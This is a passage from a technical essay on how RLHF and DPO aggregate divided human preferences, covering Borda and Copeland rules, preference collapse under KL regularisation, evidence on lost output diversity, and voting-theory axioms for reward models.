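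The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 per cent who want the blunt response falsely claimed to prefer gushing to warmth, B's Borda score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would come first. An annotator paid by the hour has little motive to do this, but users rating a chatbot's answers to a political question might have one.

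### The choice of comparisons

If C were not in the data, the blunt response (A) would come first because it beats B by 60 to 40. C changes the result because B always beats it, while A beats it less often.

Suppose the developers draw both responses in each pair from a pool in which A and B are equally common. B's score overtakes A's once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Nobody's preferences have changed, and more comparisons from the same pool would only confirm the new order.

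When a population is almost evenly divided, much smaller changes in the pool of responses can change which one DPO favours. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. When the third response's share of the pool rises from 2 to 4 per cent, DPO switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first. The second still has the higher average value, 5 against 4.5, because the average doesn't depend on the pool.

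To see how common such reversals are, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much groups of respondents favoured each answer, and checked whether a different pool of comparisons could change the Borda ranking. It could for 306 questions, about 20 per cent, and the top answer could change for 136. In half of these cases, shifting less than 23 per cent of the pool from some answers to others was enough. The figures are only a rough guide to chatbots, because the options were survey answers and the researchers inferred the strength of people's preferences from a model.

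In language-model training, the pool usually contains responses written by a language model, and the Community Alignment survey showed how alike those can be. A response's score therefore depends partly on which model wrote its opponents. Near-duplicates add to the problem because each copy counts as another opponent.

### Majority labels change the rule

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, developers often keep only the majority's choice and treat the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Each pair now has a single winner, so a response's Borda score depends on how many head-to-head majority votes it wins. Ranking responses by that number is Copeland's rule.

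In the example, A wins the majority vote against both B and C, while B beats only C, so A now comes first. Replacing individual judgments with majority votes determines whether the model favours bluntness or warmth here, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

That calculation assumes enough annotators for the majority in the data to match the majority in the population. With fewer annotators, the result lies between those of the two rules. If three randomly chosen people judge each pair, A wins the vote against B about 65 per cent of the time. The Borda scores are 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B stays first. With five people per pair, A moves ahead, 0.68 to 0.66.

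Copeland's rule has a weakness too, because it treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a 99 per cent majority. Most preference data also contain only one judgment per pair, so there is often no majority to determine.

### Strength of preference

None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less.

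The researchers suggest 80 per cent as a possible share of high-income users. To see what is at stake, suppose that including the information costs each of those users 1 unit of value, because the answer is longer, and is worth 10 units to each of the remaining 20 per cent. The average utility of including it, meaning the mean value over all users, is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

But 80 per cent of users choose the response without the information, so the response that includes it scores 1.39 lower. The gap would be the same whether the grant was worth a hundredth of a unit, 10 units or a thousand units to a poor student.

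This assumes that users always choose what they value more. If they sometimes choose what they value less, but do so less often when more is at stake, the comparisons contain some information about the strength of their preferences. Suppose each person picks the response with the grant information with probability σ(ηv), where v is the information's value to them and η is how sharply their choices depend on that value. With η = 1, about 42 per cent of choices favour the information and its score still falls, but with η = 0.1, 53 per cent do and its score rises. The logistic function is close to a straight line near zero, so when everyone is very inconsistent, the average choice follows the average value, and the score represents average utility better than it would if people chose more reliably.

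Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that explains why strong preferences have limited influence on the score. A response's Borda score is the average, over people, of the share of responses that each person ranks below it. Each person's share is at most 1, however much they love the response.

Borda scores can rank a response with a lower average value first even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response Y is valued at 3 by 90 per cent of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values Z at 2. The averages are 6 for X, 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, but the Borda scores are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25. Y comes first because 90 per cent of people prefer it to Z, compared with 60 per cent who prefer X to Z, even though those 90 per cent value Y only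 slightly more than Z.

Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. It requires comparing one person's annoyance with another's college education on a common scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Most people would probably accept the comparison in the Pell Grant case. Such a comparison is much harder to accept when two groups each insist that a political answer matters enormously to them.

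### When the score does follow average utility

Each person's value for a response is the response's average plus that person's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if these deviations are independent from one response to another, follow the same distribution for every response, and can differ by small amounts.

If every response has the same spread of deviations, a response with a higher average is more likely to beat any given opponent. It therefore has a higher Borda score and, by the theorem, a higher fitted score.

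These are essentially the simplifications in Thurstone's simplest case, equal spreads and no correlation. They are reasonable when disagreement comes from slips of attention. They fail in the Pell Grant example, because the response without the information has no spread, while the one with it has deviations of −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest. They also tend to fail when people differ in values, since someone who dislikes sympathy from a machine will mark down every warm response. This condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the ranking may still be right when the condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to be.

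### Why comparisons cannot reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can, in general, recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1. In another population, B is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. People in both populations choose B half the time. Any method that uses only the comparisons must produce the same estimate for both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one.

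In that argument each person always chooses the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for people whose choices are partly random, including those who follow Bradley-Terry models. Suppose we multiply the values of everyone in a population by 1,000 and add 999 indifferent people for each original member. The average utilities stay the same, but 99.9 per cent of the choices become coin tosses, and the split on every pair of responses is within 0.05 percentage points of even. This works for any starting population, so almost identical data are compatible with every possible ranking by average utility.

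A developer could reasonably rule out a population in which one person in a thousand cares and the rest are indifferent, because it is an extreme case. Limits on how strongly anyone can feel would narrow the possible populations and bound the worst-case loss of welfare. But the populations with values of +3 and −1, or +1 and −3, are ordinary, and modest limits would not exclude either.

### Estimating a spread as well as a score

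Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a passing mood, or the instructions the annotator was following. Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, tries to detect the effects of hidden context rather than remove it. The reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one.

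In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law with unequal spreads and no correlation. Another version divides the range of scores into ten evenly spaced values and gives each one a probability.

They first tested the method on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people value a response at 0.8 or above at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average value is still its number. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value. Response 0.9 has no higher a Borda count than response 0.4, because half of the people rank it at or near the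 bottom. The distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the responses above 0.8.

The next test used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include the standard used for each comparison. The model could initially infer the standard from the prompt, since people had written most of the harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63 per cent of the time when it used the same standard as they had.

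They measured hidden context with a version of r², the share of variance explained. It divides the variance of the mean scores across responses by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. A value of 1 means the response's text explains all the variation in how people value it. With the mean-and-spread version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the combined data. This drop is expected if the method detects the conflict between standards.

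The drop in r² is more reliable than the exact figures. The ten-value version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets, so r² depends heavily on how the model represents the spread. The researchers themselves also built the conflict into the data. A wide spread, like a split vote, can come from either disagreement or hesitation.

Accounting for the spread can also change which response ranks higher. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. This fell to 13 per cent when they used the ten-value version and ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

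Ranking by a low percentile gives a near-veto to anyone who strongly objects. That makes sense for instructions on committing a crime. For matters of taste, it would probably make responses even blander than the Borda rule does, because any distinctive response will have someone who strongly dislikes it.

### What richer data would show

Direct ratings would solve the problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people could report how much they value each response on a shared scale, ordinary least-squares regression would converge to the average utility. But a shared scale is difficult to establish, which was a reason for using comparisons.

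An easier step is to record which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are enough to estimate how much people differ. They train a network on pairs of choices to predict how often the same person would make both. The network can then estimate how often someone would choose A over B twice, even if nobody answered that question twice. If q is a person's probability of choosing A, this estimate is the average of q² across people. Subtracting the square of the average q gives the variance of q, which the test-retest studies were designed to measure.

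They use this variance to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts that A beats B with probability σ(h), where h is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The corrected version predicts

σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) V,

where V is the estimated variance of people's value gaps and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which is negative when h is positive. Recall the population in which half have a gap of 4 and half have a gap of 0. The average gap is 2 and V is 4, so at h = 2 the correction lowers the predicted win rate from 88 to 72 per cent, close to the true 74. Ordinary DPO would fit a gap of 1.05 to these people. With an accurate V, the corrected version would fit about 2.1.

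The correction relies on people with stronger preferences wavering less. If the students in the Pell Grant example never waver, two answers from each will show that the population is divided but not that the poorer students care ten times as much. Even under a Bradley-Terry model, someone with a gap of 5 picks the response they like less about once in 150 choices, and someone with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, so nobody will answer enough questions to show the difference.

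Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a model in which each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its known features, with weights that vary between people. Even with infinitely many people, one choice between two responses from each person would not reveal how the weights vary in the population, but one choice among three would.

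Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish populations that two-way comparisons cannot. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every two-way comparison splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first picks B as the best of the three, while a third of the second does. This is consistent with the earlier result that two-way comparisons can usually separate two groups, because that result applies when the number of groups is fixed in advance.

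Asking annotators for the best of three responses requires only a small change to their screen. Developers who collect rankings already have this information, but lose it when they split the rankings into separate pairs. Like all choice data, best-of-three choices show how strongly people feel only through the pattern of their inconsistencies.

The time an annotator takes to choose might help measure how strongly they prefer one response. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so a quick choice could indicate a strong preference. But annotators may also choose quickly because the responses are short or because they are in a hurry, and a developer would have to separate these causes before giving quick choices more weight.

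### Training directly for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for people with different preferences should maximise the average of their rewards. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's rewards, so a sensible rule should not depend on it. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards doesn't change a ranking by averages, but it can change a ranking by the lowest reward, because a different person may now have the lowest. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, and they choose equal weights.

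The argument accounts for differences in the zero point of people's value scales, but not in the unit. Comparisons reveal only a person's values multiplied by how consistently they choose, so someone who chooses twice as consistently counts twice as much in the average. Weighting everyone's scores equally therefore gives people equal influence only if they are all equally consistent.

If a developer accepts the average as the goal and can have one member of every user type judge every pair, a DPO-style loss from Shirali and colleagues recovers the optimal policy, given enough data. The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If the types choose independently and each follows a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of their value gaps between A and B, and dividing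 by the number of types gives the average gap.

In the population with gaps of 4 and 0, the two types both choose A 49.1 per cent of the time and both choose B 0.9 per cent of the time. The odds of agreeing on A rather than B are about 55 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds is 4, and dividing it by the two types gives the correct average gap of 2.

The loss discards the other half of the data, where the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues study losses that, like DPO's, depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. They prove that with more than three types that follow Bradley-Terry models, any such loss that reliably finds the optimal policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement.

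The share of pairs discarded grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types are each evenly divided on a pair, they all agree once in 512 times. The discarded pairs are also the hardest to interpret by any other means, because people want different things in them.

Shirali and colleagues tested the loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with three types of artificial users, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward 89.6 per cent of the time with ordinary reward modelling and 93.9 per cent with the new loss. Policies trained directly did so 67.4 per cent of the time with the ordinary loss and 71.7 per cent with the new one.

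These gains are modest, and the experiment avoided the main difficulty. When the artificial users disagreed about a pair, the researchers resampled their choices until they agreed, so every pair got a usable label. Real annotators with settled views would not change their answers when asked again.

Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the scores, relabel the data with the averages and then run ordinary DPO. This uses all the comparisons, including the disagreements. But it needs several reward models instead of one, and the developer has to know each annotator's type.

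## How optimisation enlarges the majority's share

Even when a reward model represents a 60 to 40 split perfectly, the policy trained on it may give the majority's answer almost every time. With two responses, this split corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and can be recovered from that gap. Optimisation then uses the gap to set how likely the policy is to give each response, and the resulting probabilities can be far more lopsided than 60 to 40.

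### From 60 per cent to 98 per cent

Take the user panicking about a presentation again. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the blunt response and 40 per cent the warm one, and the reference policy writes each half the time. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by e^(gap/β). Here e^gap is 1.5, the odds that a person prefers the blunt response, so

policy odds = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β).

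With β = 1, the policy produces the blunt response 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds of the blunt response are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy produces it 98 per cent of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes the more popular response if the reference policy is evenly divided between the two responses.

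| People who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β = 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2. Slocum and colleagues expect the same effect on vocabulary, so that even if people barely prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses it nearly every time.

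These figures describe the optimum. Real training usually stops short of it, so real policies may be less extreme.

Optimisation favours the response with the highest score, which isn't always the majority's choice. In the earlier example with a third, gushing response, the warm response scored about 0.31 higher than the blunt one, although 60 per cent of people preferred the blunt one. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the optimal policy would write the warm response about 96 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

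### What the reference policy contributes

Now suppose the reference policy writes the blunt response only 10 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. With β = 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 1 to 6. The trained policy therefore writes the blunt response about 14 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of people prefer it.

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 58 and the share rises to 87 per cent. Lowering β reduces the distortion from the reference policy's existing tendencies but increases the exaggeration of the majority's share. In this example the two distortions cancel at a β of about 0.16, and the policy produces the blunt response 60 per cent of the time. A different prompt would need a different β, but developers normally use one value for all prompts.

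### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues argue that such biases would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. Other researchers had blamed them on reward models that were too simple or had too little data.

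The formula for the optimal policy implies that the policy matches the reward model's preferences only if β = 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does. A better reward model or more thorough training would bring the policy closer to the optimum, but the optimum itself is biased. Stopping training early reduces the bias without removing it. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't fix it either, because the reference policy's probabilities remain in the formula.

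To see how uneven reference policies are, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. In most pairs, the reference policy gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. One likely reason is that longer responses are less probable. If each extra token has a probability of a half, ten more tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely.

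When β = 1 and the reference policy strongly favours one response, a 60 per cent majority for the other has almost no effect. If the reference policy makes the majority's response a thousand times less likely than the alternative, training changes the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. This kind of collapse favours whatever the reference policy already tended to write, and it may well erase the majority's preference.

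The probability of one exact text is a poor guide to how often a viewpoint appears. Each long, warm response is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they may be common.

### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term R(π) to replace the KL penalty, where π is the policy's probability of producing a response. They wanted maximising the average of r + R(π) to yield a policy that produces each response with probability proportional to e^r. For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry probability, so a policy trained on a 60 to 40 preference would produce them in a 60 to 40 ratio.

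At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. The quantity

r + R(π) + π R′(π)

must therefore be the same for every response. In the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this shows that R(π) + π R′(π), which is the derivative of πR(π), must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

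The terms with C₁ and C₂ add up to the same total for every policy, so only −log π matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The ordinary KL penalty also contains an entropy term, with weight β, and a term that pulls the policy towards the reference. The preference-matching regulariser gives entropy a weight of 1 and omits the reference term.

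Without the KL penalty, the new regulariser encouraged the policy to write nonsense, because it rewards spreading probability and nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained this way reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. A perplexity of 2,344 means the model was roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2,344 equally likely ones. The researchers therefore applied the new regulariser only to responses that were likely enough under the reference policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

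They tested this conditional version on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. For pairs of generated responses, they compared the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences, using a KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match. The divergence fell by about 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by about 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

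These are among the better results from several settings. In another setting, the figure for Llama fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. For the OPT result, the researchers multiplied the reward model's scores by ten because they thought the larger scores might be closer to people's true preferences. This multiplication turns a 60-to-40 preference into a 98-to-2 preference.

In the setting with the 29 per cent improvement, Llama's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on responses the reference policy already favours. The experiments show a closer match to a reward model, but they didn't test whether the policy expressed a wider range of views.

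The method also matches proportions of responses, not of viewpoints, so the red bus and blue bus problem arises again. Suppose people are evenly divided between bluntness and warmth, but the possible responses are one blunt text and three nearly identical warm ones, all with the same score. The matching policy produces each a quarter of the time, so it is warm 75 per cent of the time.

### Keeping the reference but weakening its pull

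Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the KL penalty but give them separate weights. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying close to the reference policy. For two responses, the optimal odds are

(reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α).

Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. If the reference policy writes the blunt response 10 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of people prefer it, the trained policy writes it 55 per cent of the time with α = 1 and β = 0.1. Under the same conditions, ordinary training gives 14 per cent with β = 1 and 87 per cent with β = 0.1.

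The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised temperature. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied output, but it flattens the probabilities of each next token and soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. One variety measure was GPT-4o mini's rating of how much the responses disagreed with one another, which comes closer to measuring variety of viewpoints than text similarity does.

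Quality still declined as α rose, and the best results came from values between ordinary training and full proportionality. Developers who use the method must therefore decide how much quality to give up for variety.

### Evidence from finished models

The theory predicts that preference tuning narrows a model's output. Testing this requires separating the wording of responses, their meaning, and the viewpoints they express, because these can vary independently. For example, a model could phrase one opinion in twenty ways, or express two opposed opinions in nearly the same words.

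Early studies found that language models lost variety in both their text and the viewpoints they expressed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF made summaries less varied in wording and meaning. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and co-workers that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99 per cent.

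For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

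This evidence concerns similarity in meaning and wording, not the loss of minority viewpoints. It also doesn't show that preference tuning caused the similarity, because the study didn't compare models before and after tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared training data as one possibility.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity figures look more dramatic than they are. Two responses to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 seems extreme when the baseline is responses to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method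 meant to increase variety, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to relabel the original metaphors. The river appeared in 90 per cent of them, and the rest used many less common images. The answers are concentrated, but nobody has established how often people would choose the river. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

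### Which stage of training narrows output?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Olmo 3 models before and after each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 is a family of open models with saved copies from every stage. Each model generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the outputs, measured with embeddings, changed as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety.

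| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the loss of variety in Instruct and very little of it in Think. Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons. The researchers attribute much of Think's early loss to its training examples, which came from only two other language models. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept 93 per cent of the original variety on average.

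This weakens any claim that preference tuning alone makes models sound alike, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic of the 60 to 40 example. Some of Olmo's preference pairs came from an AI judge, so the DPO stage did not cleanly test what happens when people's preferences are split.

The training data also affect how much preference tuning narrows output. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Its score for variety of meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after RLHF with PPO. With fine-tuning on the news domain, the score was 0.30 or 0.31 with or without preference tuning.

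On creative writing prompts, the Olmo Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that the model's writing had become more diverse.

Viewpoints are harder to assess. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial subjects, the variety of meaning in Think's responses fell by 78 per cent. Yet according to a classifier that detects contradictions, those responses still tended to contradict each other, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. The Olmo experiments measured variety, but measuring directly how much the majority's share grows would require comparing the positions in a model's responses with the proportions of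 people who hold them, before and after preference tuning.

### When to match the population

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual or practical question wants the best answer, not a random draw from public opinion. If 30 per cent of people believe a false claim about a medicine, a model that repeated it to 30 per cent of users would be worse than one that never did. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or preference.

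Some of the lost variety consists of errors. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct outputs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38 per cent remained.

Sharpening can also be useful when disagreement is noise. If everyone wants the same thing and 40 per cent of the labels are mistakes, a policy that picks the majority's response 98 per cent of the time has corrected the mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may explain why their method did worse when they pushed it towards full proportionality.

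Even for pure matters of taste, a policy that matches the proportions of users' preferences pleases fewer people on a single try. If 60 per cent of users want the blunt response and 40 per cent the warm one, a policy that is always blunt gives 60 per cent of users what they want. A matching policy pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, because it chooses without knowing who is asking. Matching does spread the disappointment more evenly, since users who want warmth get it 40 per cent of the time instead of never. If those users care much more than the others, matching may still be the better policy.

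The case for matching is stronger when people can ask again. A user who wants the warm response and asks for three versions has a 78 per cent chance of seeing it under the matching policy, but only a 5 per cent chance under the policy with β = 0.1. The case is also stronger for brainstorming and for hard problems where a program can check many attempts. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10 per cent on hard school-level problems with 128 attempts each.

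Matching the proportions of opinion is most clearly the right target when the output represents a population, as when a researcher uses a model to simulate answers to a survey. A model that gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time would make a divided public look nearly unanimous. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) lists surveys, recommendations and brainstorming among the tasks where lost variety matters, and says that the loss does no harm where only one value is correct.

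Matching is a bad idea where the minority's preferred response would do harm. If 5 per cent of annotators favoured helping with a violent crime, a matching policy would help one time in twenty.

Contested political questions need a response that explains several views. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among education and job training, a basic income, and lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. A model that sampled answers in those proportions would give each user one opinion and leave out the other three. A single response that explained all four would inform every user better, and a developer could safely let the policy produce it nearly every time.

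## Voting-theory tests and other aggregation rules

Social choice theorists test rules for collective decisions against axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should meet. Because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, much of what voting theorists know about Borda's rule also applies to reward models. Some results change because a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared.

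The best-known result in voting theory is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule always ranks A above B when everyone does, and its order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides.

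Bradley-Terry scores avoid dictatorship by violating the condition about A and B, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This happened in the earlier example, when adding the gushing response moved the warm response above the blunt one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using 2,048 artificial comparisons based on their example of five people ranking colours. The RLHF policy almost always answered blue, the majority's choice, when blue and red were the only options, but almost always answered red after the researchers added green.

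Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that training a model on a group's preferences is hopeless. It assumes that the rule uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. It also requires the rule to handle every possible set of rankings, and real ones may be more orderly. For example, if everyone has a favourite response length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, majority votes give a consistent ranking. Finally, the theorem is about a single collective ranking, which a developer doesn't need if different users can receive different responses.

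### Unanimity

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred one should get the higher score. Borda's rule passes this test. When everyone ranks D above C, any annotator who ranks C above some third response also ranks D above it, so D wins at least as often as C against every other response.

That argument assumes each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models can fail the test when they compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response.

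A similar small example has two features, warmth and detail. Three quarters of the annotators value both equally. The other quarter dislike warmth and don't care about detail. Annotators compare all six pairs of responses equally often and always choose the response they value more.

| Response | Warmth | Detail | Value to the 75% | Value to the 25% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 60 | 145 | −85 | 1.34 |
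| B | 60 | 60 | 120 | −60 | 0.92 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 21 | −9 | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers D to C, yet D gets the lower score. A and B differ only in warmth, so the model can fit A beating B three quarters of the time only by putting a large weight on warmth. That weight also accounts for most of the wins of A and B over C and D, so detail gets little weight. In the best fit, a point of warmth counts more than eight times as much as a point of detail. D has two points more detail than C but one point less warmth, so its score is lower.

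Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why disagreement matters here. If all the annotators had the same tastes, training could keep raising the weights until every pair was in the right order. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap increases the loss because it makes the minority's choices very improbable. This limits how large the weights can grow, and within that limit training favors the pairs that affect the loss most. Hollender and Kraiczy show that an explicit limit on the weights can produce the same failure with a single annotator.

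Making the reward model more flexible does not necessarily prevent this failure. It provably remains possible when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, and when the score comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the network's weights. Three annotators are enough to produce the failure in both cases. The counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. With two features and a polynomial of degree d, the counterexample used in the proof has d(d + 1) + 2 responses.

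These proofs show that failures exist, but not how often they occur. They also assume that annotators' tastes are linear in the features and that the features stay fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network. In the example, D and C are nearly the same response, so confusing them would do little harm. A failure on two clearly different responses would worry me more, but these constructions don't provide one.

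Unanimity is also rare among large groups of people. Hollender and Kraiczy think the test matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If response A is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than B, a reward model that scores B higher is hard to defend.

Replacing individual judgments with majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only the majority's preference on each pair of responses, and must return a feasible ranking (one that some weighted sum of features could produce), it sometimes violates unanimity. They designed a rule that satisfies unanimity and follows the majority on every pair whenever a feasible ranking can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and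 real preference data.

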